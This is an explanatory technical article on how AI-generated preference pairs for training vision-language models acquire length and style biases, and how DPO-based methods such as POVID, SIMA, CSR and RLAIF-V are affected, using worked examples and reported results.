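# AI-generated preference data for vision-language models: how style and length biases arise and what they do to training

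## Preference pairs, DPO and what counts as noise

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It can, for example, read a street sign in a photograph, count the people at a table or explain a chart. After the main training, developers often tune such a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question about the same image. A person or another AI model marks one answer as better (the *chosen* answer) and the other as worse (the *rejected* answer). Since about 2023, AI models have written and marked a growing share of these pairs, because human annotation is slow and expensive. But the two answers in a machine-made pair tend to differ in length and wording as well as in correctness, so training can teach the model to prefer a certain length or phrasing instead of teaching it to base its answers on the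 image.

### Why the answers go wrong

A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and an adapter maps these into the space where the language model represents words. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

The language model usually exists before an encoder is attached to it. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team took a pretrained language model, kept it fixed while they trained the encoders to fit it, and then trained all the parts together. A model built this way already gives some answers a high probability based on the question alone. If the question is about the colour of a banana, "yellow" is likely whatever the picture shows. When that expectation outweighs the image, the result is a hallucination, a statement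 that the image does not support. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, describe the typical failure as plausible language that contradicts the picture or lacks logic.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good example answers, can itself introduce false expectations. Open models in the LLaVA family tend to answer "Yes" to yes-or-no questions, and Wadhawan and colleagues trace this habit to fine-tuning data in which the answer to most such questions was "Yes". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later training stage used to remove similar false expectations left by fine-tuning, with exercises such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces.

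Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only answers worth copying, so nothing marks "six planes" as a mistake when the picture has four. Preference training adds examples of mistakes. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on an open model series from Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents these negative examples as the core advantage of reinforcement learning, a term it uses to include preference training on stored answers, because they make low-quality answers less likely. People also often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). According to the overview *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), which deals with language models in general, training on a fixed set of comparisons mostly reweights behaviour that the model can already produce. If the same holds for images, such training can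 make a model that is able to count planes report its count more reliably, but it will do less for a model that cannot count them.

### From human to machine labels

The first preference datasets for vision-language models came from human annotators. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) counts 10,000 samples in LLaVA-RLHF and 1,400 in RLHF-V, both of which focused on whether answers were faithful to the image. It puts the cost of a LLaVA-RLHF sample at 50 cents. For their own dataset, Li and colleagues sampled answers from a pool of 12 models and had GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision-language model, rate each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. This produced 399,400 pairs from 82,400 instructions, at 0.4 cents per sample. By these figures, AI annotation was 125 times cheaper. The paper's text gives a factor of about 45, which is inconsistent with those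 costs but would still be a large saving.

GPT-4V's cheap labels were not arbitrary. On 200 randomly drawn comparisons, it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with one another. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) then took its labels from open models instead of the commercial GPT-4V. Both approaches are commonly called AI-generated feedback, which covers pairs whose answers, labels or both come from AI models.

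### The DPO loss

Most of the work on these datasets trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ in line with the human comparisons. They then train the language model to earn a high score, with a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the second step has a solution that one can write down directly:

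$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model for a given reward, in other words, is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high-scoring answers. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very costly even to estimate, but it depends only on the input and so drops out of any comparison between two answers to the same question. A comparison is all that the method needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Putting the expression for the reward into that model yields the DPO loss, which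 training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

where

$$m=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $x$ is the input, here the image together with the question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
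- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with its adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to the answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training, normally just after supervised fine-tuning.
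- $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Each of the two bracketed differences is the logarithm of a ratio, as in the equation for $r(x,y)$, and multiplied by $\beta$ it is an implicit reward. A model gives a probability to an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and Yu and colleagues write the implicit reward out token by token. With the input restored, it reads

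$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $T$ is the number of tokens. A longer answer therefore contributes more terms.

The reward margin, $m$ in the loss, is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. It measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The share of pairs with a positive margin is the reward accuracy. When training starts, the two models are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss per pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has doubled the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference model and halved the rejected answer's. The margin is then $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)$,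 about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs with negative margins change the model's weights most, and each pair's effect shrinks as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

The image enters the formula only as part of $x$, and no term depends on whether the margin grew because of anything in the picture. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of models that interpret pathology slides, points out that the question alone makes one of the two answers more likely, so the loss can fall without the model using the slide.

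### Four answers about some planes

Wadhawan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a photograph of four planes and the question "How many planes are visible in the image?" The table gives the correct answer and three wrong ones that could be paired with it as the rejected response. Edit distance is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the correct answer into each wrong one.

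| Answer | Text | Words | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "There are four planes visible in the image." | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong number only | "There are six planes visible in the image." | 8 | 1 |
| Wrong and longer | "There are seven planes visible in the sky in the image", then a remark on the bright white trail behind each | 18 | 11 |
| Wrong and reworded | "Five planes can be seen in the image." | 8 | 5 |

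The answer with "six" is a hard negative, meaning a rejected answer that closely resembles the chosen one but is wrong on the point of the question. It shares its first two words with the correct answer, so their terms cancel exactly in the reward margin, and the margin depends only on the number and what follows it. The reworded answer is as long as the correct one but opens differently, so the margin can grow just because the model learns to favour sentences that begin with "There are". With the longer answer, the margin would also grow if the model became less likely to add detail.

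The planes in the photograph may well leave white trails, in which case the longer, rejected answer contains a true observation that the chosen one lacks. Only one word in eighteen is certainly wrong, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) raises the same problem for reinforcement learning methods that give one reward to an entire answer, since the hallucinated part is often small and the rest faithful.

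A single pair of this kind does no harm. Length bias means that, across a dataset, an answer's length helps predict whether it is chosen or rejected, regardless of its correctness. Style bias is the same kind of link for wording, format or level of detail. Both come in degrees, and careful editing does not always remove them. In another example from Wadhawan and colleagues, about a man and a baby elephant, the correct answer has 12 words and the hard negative has 16, because "next to" is shorter than the false description that replaces it.

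### Random and systematic noise

Wadhawan and colleagues call these length and style differences "noise". The word usually suggests wrong labels, and wrong labels do occur. An annotator's attention slips, or a judge model (a model that scores or compares answers) misreads a picture. If such errors strike pairs at random, they weaken the training signal without turning it round. Suppose that accident flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. For pairs with margin $m$, the expected loss is

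$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With one label in ten wrong, the best margin is $\log 9$, about 2.2. Perfect labels would push it higher without limit, but it is still positive, and it stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Random noise can still do damage, since a model that goes over a small dataset many times may memorise the errors one by one. More data from the same source reduces the problem.

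Systematic noise consists of errors or cues that follow some feature of the answers, such as length, and more data does not reduce it. If the chosen answer is the shorter one in 80% of pairs, a model that merely favours short answers can reach a reward accuracy of 80% without using the image, whether there are a hundred pairs or a million. Length is then a shortcut, a cue that lets the model predict the label in the training data without learning the skill the label was meant to teach.

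As an extreme case, Li and colleagues ignored GPT-4V's ratings, marked the longest answer to each question as chosen and marked a randomly drawn shorter one as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, the perception score of their 7-billion-parameter model on MME, a general test of vision-language models, fell from 1439 to 1334. DPO on pairs based on the ratings raised it from 1439 to 1540. Labels that follow length can therefore make a model worse, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of plain error, because the longest answer must often have been wrong.

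All three labels in the planes example are correct, since four is the right number and six, seven and five are not. Every annotator would approve the pairs, even though the wording of two of them gives the label away. The usual check on machine-made data, whether people agree with the labels, therefore does not detect this fault. Yu and colleagues report that people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs their method produced, which is good evidence that the labels are right. But a dataset that paired correct answers about planes with long, wrong ones would score 100%. Yu and colleagues treated wording as a confounding factor and tried to remove it by sampling both answers from the same model under the same conditions.

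### Preference data in the models of 2025 and 2026

DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers during training, and a rule or another model scores them. Developers of current vision-language models use either or both, and the Qwen series has moved from DPO to online reinforcement learning. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (February 2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and DPO as the two stages after pretraining. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) lists fine-tuning, distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) and then reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps DPO for the component that produces speech, using preference pairs from human annotators, while the component that reads images and writes text goes through distillation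 and reinforcement learning. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (September 2026) trains its text-writing component the same way.

Other projects keep the offline stage as preparation for online training. InternVL3.5 was first trained on about 200,000 pairs with mixed preference optimisation, which adds two terms to the DPO loss: a loss based on whether each answer is good or bad on its own, and the ordinary loss for imitating text. Online reinforcement learning on about 70,000 questions followed. The offline stage was included largely because it is cheaper and several models can share the same stored answers, though its performance ceiling is generally lower. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order, with DPO on answers sampled from the model's own pretrained version, followed by reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also describes this order for an NVIDIA model, with four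 rounds of reinforcement learning after the preference stage.

NVIDIA's developers labelled their sampled answers by whether the outcome was correct, so a judge model's stylistic preferences could not affect the labels. Correct and incorrect answers could still differ in length, however, which would leave a length cue in the data. Online training can also still involve judge models. For open-ended questions, where no rule can settle what is correct, Qwen3-VL's developers had other Qwen models score each answer against a reference answer. Any bias in those judges towards a particular length or style would enter the training through the reward.

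## Writing the two answers

Developers obtain the two answers of a preference pair in four ways. They collect answers from several models, have a stronger model correct a model's answer, have a model corrupt a trusted answer, or sample several answers from the model they are about to train. The method determines the source of each answer, and the sources largely determine how the two answers differ in length and style.

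Every language model has a typical style, which includes how it opens an answer, how long its sentences are, how often it hedges ("possibly", "appears to be") and how much detail it gives. This style comes from the texts and example answers used in training and from the instructions the model receives for each answer. Together, these traits can help identify which model wrote an answer. They do no harm if they appear equally often in the chosen and rejected answers, but they produce a style bias if one model writes more of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones.

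*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes three descriptions of the same outdoor market. One is the reference answer from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, which LLaVA's developers produced with GPT-4. It begins "The image captures" and has 117 words in six sentences. LLaVA-1.5 wrote the other two, which both begin "The image depicts a lively" and have 96 and 100 words, also in six sentences each. If a developer paired the reference with either of LLaVA's answers, either the third word or the length would reveal which answer LLaVA wrote. A pair made of LLaVA's two answers has neither cue. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how large such differences are on average.

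### Answers from several models

VLFeedback, which uses a pool of 12 models and GPT-4V as judge, is an example of the first approach. How much the models' writing habits bias such data depends on how unequal the models are. Suppose that a developer always pairs an answer from model A, which is right on 80% of questions, with one from model B, which is right on 40%, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. If the two models err independently, only A is right on 48% of the questions and only B on 8%. A therefore wrote the chosen answer in 48 of every 56 pairs, or 86%. A reward model could reach 86% accuracy on these pairs just by recognising A's wording.

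In the planes example, A might write "There are four planes visible in the image" and B "Five planes can be seen in the image", so the label correlates with the opening words as well as the number. The chosen answers will be longer if the stronger models write more, and shorter if they write less. If the models were equally accurate, each would write half of the chosen answers in such pairs, and their writing habits would no longer predict the label.

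### A correction by a stronger model

A stronger model can instead rewrite another model's answer to remove its mistakes. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. HA-DPO (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an example. Wang and colleagues describe it as using GPT to rewrite machine-written answers. The developer needs no separate judge, and the rejected answers contain mistakes that a model actually made.

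The disadvantage is that, unless the developer takes precautions, the stronger model writes the chosen answer in every pair and the original model writes the rejected one. If the original model wrote "There are six planes visible in the image", a minimal correction would change one word. But a stronger model might well return "The image shows four planes, each leaving a white trail", which also changes the opening and the level of detail. Corrections can also shorten an answer by removing an invented object or lengthen it by adding a missing one. To make style a weaker cue to the label, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 reword both answers, leaving the mistakes in the rejected one.

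### A trusted answer and a corrupted copy

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue that comparing two machine-written answers is poorly suited to images, because both may be wrong, leaving the model no correct description to learn from. Their method, POVID, uses existing answers they trusted as the chosen side. They took these from 17,000 random examples in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which LLaVA's developers had used for supervised fine-tuning. The examples include captions, simple questions and reasoning problems. For the rejected side, they used both GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, the model they were training.

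GPT-4V received the image, the question and the trusted answer. For captions, its instructions were to keep the main meaning but introduce errors. It could add objects that often occur in such scenes but are absent from this one, or change numbers, relations between things, or attributes such as colour. The instructions set no limit on length.

In the paper's example of a corrupted caption, the extra words come from fishing poles that GPT-4V invented. The trusted caption, about two men in a small boat, has 89 words, and the corrupted one has 107. The three sentences that mention the poles grew by 20 words in total. Changing "standing" to "sitting" didn't affect the length, and the false claim that both men are watching television shortened the caption by two words.

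Editing an answer to make it false tends to make it longer. The editor can replace a true detail, which hardly changes the length, or add a false one, which increases it. Leaving a detail out shortens the answer but usually keeps it true. An invented object may also need further mentions to fit the rest of the text. Wadhawan and colleagues saw the same tendency while building their dataset, VaPR, where general editing instructions often made answers wordier or changed their style. They also found that the rejected answer was longer in 76% of POVID's pairs.

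Zhou, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4V different instructions for questions. If the answer was short, GPT-4V only inserted an error. If the question required reasoning, GPT-4V first rewrote the trusted answer as a reason followed by a result, then wrote a second version with mistakes in the reason, changing the result only if the mistakes required it. Although GPT-4V wrote both answers in these reasoning pairs, their styles could still differ. In the printed example, about a person standing beside water, the correct reason has 15 words and the corrupted one has 27. Only the corrupted reason contains a hedge, "what appears to be a few buildings".

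For the short planes question, the instructions would allow GPT-4V to change only "four" to "six", which gives a hard negative. They would also allow the 18-word answer about seven planes and their white trails.

#### Errors from distorted images

The model in training supplies further rejected answers while the training runs. To provoke its mistakes, Zhou, Cui and colleagues mix random noise into the image:

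$$v_k=\sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\;v+\sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

Here $v$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\xi_k$ falls from near one towards zero as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. As noise hides more of the image, the model relies more on what it has learned from text. In the paper's illustration, the image shows a knife and a plate, and the model continues a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. Its most likely next word is "plate" for the clear image and "fork" after 500 steps. After 999 steps it is "pixel", because the noise has become the most conspicuous thing in the image. The training used 500 steps.

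The model does not write a free description of the noisy image. At each position $i$ it receives the trusted answer up to that point and supplies the token it finds most likely to come next:

$$y^{n}_{i}=\arg\max_{t}\;\pi_\theta(t\mid v_k,\,q,\,y_{w,<i})$$

where $q$ is the question and $y_{w,<i}$ is the part of the trusted answer before position $i$. For the planes, "There are" might lead to "six". The next guess, however, follows "There are four" and not "There are six", so the text returns to the trusted wording, and the result may be "There are six planes visible in the image." Because the procedure produces one token for each token of the trusted answer, the two sides have the same length by construction, and much of their wording coincides. On the other hand, a series of separate guesses need not form a coherent text.

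POVID's loss compares the trusted answer with both rejected ones. Let $\ell$ stand for an answer's implicit reward before multiplication by $\beta$. The loss for one example is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\ell(y_w\mid x)-\beta_1\,\ell(y^{t}\mid x)-\beta_2\,\ell(y^{n}\mid x^{n})\big)$$

where $y^{t}$ is GPT-4V's corrupted text, $y^{n}$ is the answer provoked by noise, $x^{n}$ is the input with the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. Zhou, Cui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 for three epochs (passes through the data) on GPT-4V's corruptions alone, and then for one epoch with the combined loss.

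They tested the captions with CHAIR, a measure that counts objects mentioned in a caption but absent from the picture. Before training, 66.8% of the model's captions contained at least one such object. Training on GPT-4V's corruptions alone lowered this to 39.6%, on the noisy images alone to 50.4%, and on both to 31.8%. The noisy-image pairs contain no length cue, so length cannot explain the improvement they produced. The larger effect of GPT-4V's corruptions is harder to interpret, because if rejected captions tend to be longer and contain additional objects, a model can lower its CHAIR score by learning to mention fewer things.

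### Two answers from the model in training

Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data. Using the same model for both answers removes differences between models, but the two answers can still differ in length and style.

#### SIMA

In SIMA, a method from Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 writes both answers and chooses between them. The 17,000 prompts come from the detailed-description and complex-reasoning parts of LLaVA-Instruct-150K. For each prompt, the model writes one answer with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and the other with temperature sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn.

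The same model then acts as the critic. It receives the image, the question, both answers, the reference answer and two worked examples of a comparison. It is prompted to pick the answer that describes the objects, their relations and their attributes more accurately, using the reference answer as a guide. DPO training on the resulting pairs then runs for three epochs with the 7-billion-parameter model and one with the 13-billion-parameter model, which overfitted more easily.

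SIMA relies on more outside help than "self-improvement" in the paper's title suggests, because the critic is given a reference answer that the model did not write. With this reference, the critic's choices matched human choices on 89.8% of 500 pairs, and on 78.2% when Wang and colleagues left out the three criteria. The critic's reasons are not always sound. In the market example, it criticized the sampled answer for mentioning a mobile phone and a backpack, which it said were missing from the reference. However, both the reference and the answer that the critic chose mention a backpack.

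The decoding method can become a cue for which answer is preferred. In the market example, answer 1 is sampled and answer 2 is greedy. If all 500 pairs follow this order, the critic preferred the greedy answer in 57% of them and the human judges preferred it in 63%. In that case, DPO could improve its objective slightly just by making the model's most predictable wording even more probable.

The two answers often differ too little. Wadhawan and colleagues found that 20% of SIMA's pairs were duplicates. The reward margin between an answer and itself is always zero, so training on such a pair doesn't change the model. On the planes question, greedy decoding might give "There are four planes visible in the image", and the sample could easily be the same sentence. The pair is useful only if the sample gives a different number. A higher temperature makes that more likely, and Wang and colleagues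 got better results at higher temperatures, but it also makes the rest of the sentence more likely to change.

#### CSR

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, generate more candidates and replace the critic with a numerical score. Their method, CSR, uses about 13,000 prompts from the same two parts of LLaVA's data. The model first writes several candidates for the opening sentence. Each candidate sentence $s$ with $N$ tokens then receives two scores:

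$$R_T(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(s_t\mid x,s_{<t}),\qquad R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(F_I(v),F_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

$R_T$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the sentence, where $x$ includes any sentences already written. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a common space: $F_I(v)$ is the vector for the image, $F_T(s)$ is the vector for the sentence, and the cosine is larger the more closely they point in the same direction. The combined score is

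$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

with $\lambda=0.9$ in the main experiments. The sentences with the highest and the lowest scores go forward, the model writes several continuations for each, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. The answer with the highest total becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest total the rejected one. After DPO, the trained model writes new answers to the same prompts and also serves as the new reference model. The main experiments ran for three rounds.

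The scoring favours short sentences, because every additional token multiplies $R_T$ by a number below one, but it also favours answers with many sentences, because an answer's total is a sum of sentence scores that are never negative. Wadhawan and colleagues found that the rejected answer is longer in 62% of CSR's pairs. The printed formulas imply that the chosen answers should be longer, since $R_I$ can reach 100 while $R_T$ cannot exceed 1, so the number of sentences should matter far more than their length. Zhou, Fan and colleagues may have scaled the scores differently in practice, since the average rewards they report are close to 0.5.

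Using one model to write both answers does not guarantee similar wording either. CSR's search penalizes similarity between candidates, and two answers that diverge in the first sentence continue from different texts. Wadhawan and colleagues measured an average edit distance of 97 words between CSR's chosen and rejected answers, the largest of the five datasets they compared. Part of that distance may reflect answer length, since longer answers have more words to change. The average for RLAIF-V, which also samples both answers from one model, was 62 words.

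An answer to the planes question needs only one sentence, so CSR would compare complete answers, perhaps "There are four planes visible in the image" and "The picture shows several planes crossing a clear blue sky". CLIP scores each sentence as a whole, without checking the number separately. CSR could therefore rank the vaguer sentence higher, and a wrong number could lower an answer's score only slightly.

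The method nevertheless reduced hallucination, and shorter captions cannot explain all of the effect. After three rounds, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 21.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while average caption length fell from 89 to 83. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 48.3% to 28.0% even though average length rose from 90 to 108. The chosen and rejected answers also became harder to tell apart, as the difference between their average rewards shrank from 0.033 in the first round to 0.026 in the third.

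### Borrowed mistakes and the model's own

The choice between corrupted answers and sampled ones depends partly on which mistakes are worth learning from. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4V may insert errors that the model in training would never make, so learning to avoid them helps little. Zhou, Fan and colleagues add that the model can easily tell such answers apart from its own. To test this, they took 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5 for which CSR had selected a chosen and a rejected answer, and had GPT-4 make the chosen answers wrong while keeping their format and order as far as possible. They then compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gave to the answers. GPT-4's wrong answers were easier to separate from the chosen ones than the model's own rejected answers were.

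This is the most direct evidence here that the author of an answer matters, but it does not isolate the effect of style. GPT-4's versions could be improbable because of their wording or because LLaVA-1.5 already assigned the inserted errors a low probability. Zhou, Fan and colleagues consider the result only partial support for their view.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the reference answers as the chosen answers and LLaVA's own answers as the rejected ones, so an answer's author always determined its label. The share of captions with invented objects fell from 50.8% to 47.3%, compared with 40.9% for SIMA. The result may have been weaker because the model learned to prefer the reference author's style, or because LLaVA had already seen the reference answers during fine-tuning and had less left to learn from them.

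The papers' own comparisons do not show which approach works best. POVID lowered the share of captions with invented objects by 35 percentage points in the paper that introduced it, by 13.6 points in the CSR paper and by 2.4 points in the SIMA paper. The tests differed, with the CSR paper using 500 images and the SIMA paper 5,000. Because the results for a single method vary this much, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. An experiment in which two models expressed the same error, each in its own words, would test the effect of authorship more directly.

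Some methods need more resources than others to collect the answers, but the training itself takes little compute. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on a single A100 graphics processor took 15 hours with SIMA and about 3.5 hours with CSR. The POVID paper reports 6 hours in one place and 20 in another.

In the table below, the measured gaps come from Wadhawan and colleagues. Their length gap is the average absolute difference in tokens, and their style gap is the average edit distance in words. Entries marked "inferred" are based on the procedures rather than measured.

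| Method | Author of chosen | Author of rejected | Who or what decides | Likely length gap | Likely style gap | Cost of the answers and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models (VLFeedback) | Any of 12 models | Any of 12 models | GPT-4V's ratings | Depends on the models (inferred) | Large (inferred) | 0.4 cents per sample (reported) |
| Correction (HA-DPO) | GPT, correcting and rewording another model's answer | GPT, rewording the other model's answer with its mistakes left in | The procedure: the correction wins | 18 tokens (measured) | 49 words (measured) | GPT rewrites of both answers (inferred) |
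| Corruption (POVID with GPT-4V) | LLaVA's fine-tuning data, partly recast by GPT-4V | GPT-4V | The procedure: the trusted answer wins | 16 tokens, rejected usually longer (measured) | 30 words (measured) | One GPT-4V edit for each of 17,000 answers (inferred) |
| Distorted image (POVID with noise) | LLaVA's fine-tuning data | Model in training | The procedure: the trusted answer wins | None (inferred) | Small (inferred) | One additional pass through the model per pair (inferred) |
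| Greedy against sampled answer (SIMA) | Model in training | Model in training | The same model, with a reference answer | Small (inferred) | Small, with 20% duplicates (measured) | Two answers and one comparison per prompt (inferred) |
| Sentence-by-sentence search (CSR) | Model in training | Model in training | CLIP score and the model's own probabilities | 27 tokens (measured) | 97 words (measured) | Many candidate sentences per prompt, in each of three rounds (inferred) |

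## Letting a model decide which answer is better

Some of the methods above need no judge. POVID, for example, always rejects the corrupted answer. But when a developer samples several answers without knowing which are right, a judge model has to choose between them. If the judge tends to prefer long or short answers, the data will have a length bias, even when a single model wrote all the answers under the same conditions.

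### Rating whole answers

The most direct method is to show the judge complete answers and ask how good they are. For each instruction in VLFeedback, Li and colleagues randomly selected at least four of their 12 models to answer. The instructions ranged from ordinary image descriptions to medical questions and prompts meant to provoke harmful output. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four answers in one request. It scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, on a scale up to 5, and gave reasons for its scores. Li and colleagues then compared the answers in pairs, labelled the one with the higher average score as "chosen", and discarded ties, so four answers could give up to six pairs.

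Averaging the scores can hide why an answer won. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, while another scores 3, 4 and 5. The first wins on average, 4.3 to 4.0, even though it is less faithful to the image. DPO uses only the preference label, so it would train the model to favor the less faithful answer.

GPT-4V's scores for helpfulness and faithfulness may not have been independent. Their distributions were very similar, and Li and colleagues suggest that how helpful an answer seemed influenced its faithfulness score. The averages for individual models are consistent with this. GPT-4V's own answers averaged 4.54 for helpfulness and 4.60 for faithfulness, and the lowest-rated model's answers averaged 1.52 for both. But a model that misreads pictures is also unhelpful, so the two scores would be correlated even with a perfect judge.

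GPT-4V rated its own answers alongside those of weaker models and gave itself an overall average of 4.70, well ahead of the next best, 3.95. Much of that lead was probably deserved, but it meant that the chosen answer was usually in GPT-4V's style. To test the effect of authorship alone, Li and colleagues ignored the ratings and always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen. DPO on these pairs lowered their model's perception score on MME from 1439 to 1210, an even larger drop than always choosing the longest answer caused. The answers themselves were useful, since supervised fine-tuning on them raised the score to 1583. DPO on the rated pairs also improved the model, so the ratings must have carried information beyond who wrote each answer.

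Other developers change the judge but still rank answers. Synth-Align uses a trained reward model, which takes little compute to run on many answers but can pass on any preference for length learned from its training data. Anyprefer gives the judge tools and adds a feedback loop. Tools can help a judge only with what they check, so an object detector, for instance, would not show whether a long explanation is sound.

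### Checking one claim at a time

A paragraph about a picture may contain a dozen statements, and a judge that gives one overall score has to check and weigh them all at once. RLAIF-V breaks this task into smaller ones, with Yu and colleagues scoring each answer in the following steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
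3. A vision-language model looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no".
4. The answer loses one point for every claim for which "no" is more probable than "yes".

The score of an answer $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$ is therefore

$$S(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one.

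The long answer in the planes example makes at least three claims: that there are seven planes, that they are in the sky and that each leaves a white trail. A judge that can count the planes would reject only the first, giving the answer a score of −1. "There are four planes visible in the image" would score 0 and be preferred. The judge never sees the two answers side by side, so the longer one's extra detail cannot bias it.

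To test whether the splitting helped, Yu and colleagues changed only the scoring, having the same judge give each answer one overall score from a long prompt with several criteria. They also trained on the same amount of data from VLFeedback, and on pairs that a smaller judge had labelled claim by claim. The table shows how often people agreed with the labels, and how often the trained models mentioned objects that were not in the picture when tested on Object HalBench, which asks for detailed image descriptions.

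| Labels | Human agreement | Answers with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole answer, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 66.7% | 53.1% | 26.2% |
| Claim by claim, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% | 17.5% |
| VLFeedback, rated by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% | 21.0% |

The model started at 54.5% on the middle measure, so training on the whole-answer labels barely helped. Those labels may have been close to random. Yu and colleagues counted a person as agreeing with a label whenever the person judged the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement. If people considered a third of the pairs equal, labels assigned by coin toss would reach 66.7% agreement.

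The smaller differences in agreement deserve less weight. Three of the four rates match fractions of 30 (29/30, 20/30 and 27/30), so the samples may have been small. The comparison with VLFeedback also reflects differences besides the labels, because VLFeedback's answers came from other models and GPT-4V rated them on more than accuracy.

A judge that checks single claims does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, judged its own answers this way, the share of answers with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. But collecting the data for the 7-billion-parameter model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, compared with 6 hours for training.

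### Judges that reward detail without checking it

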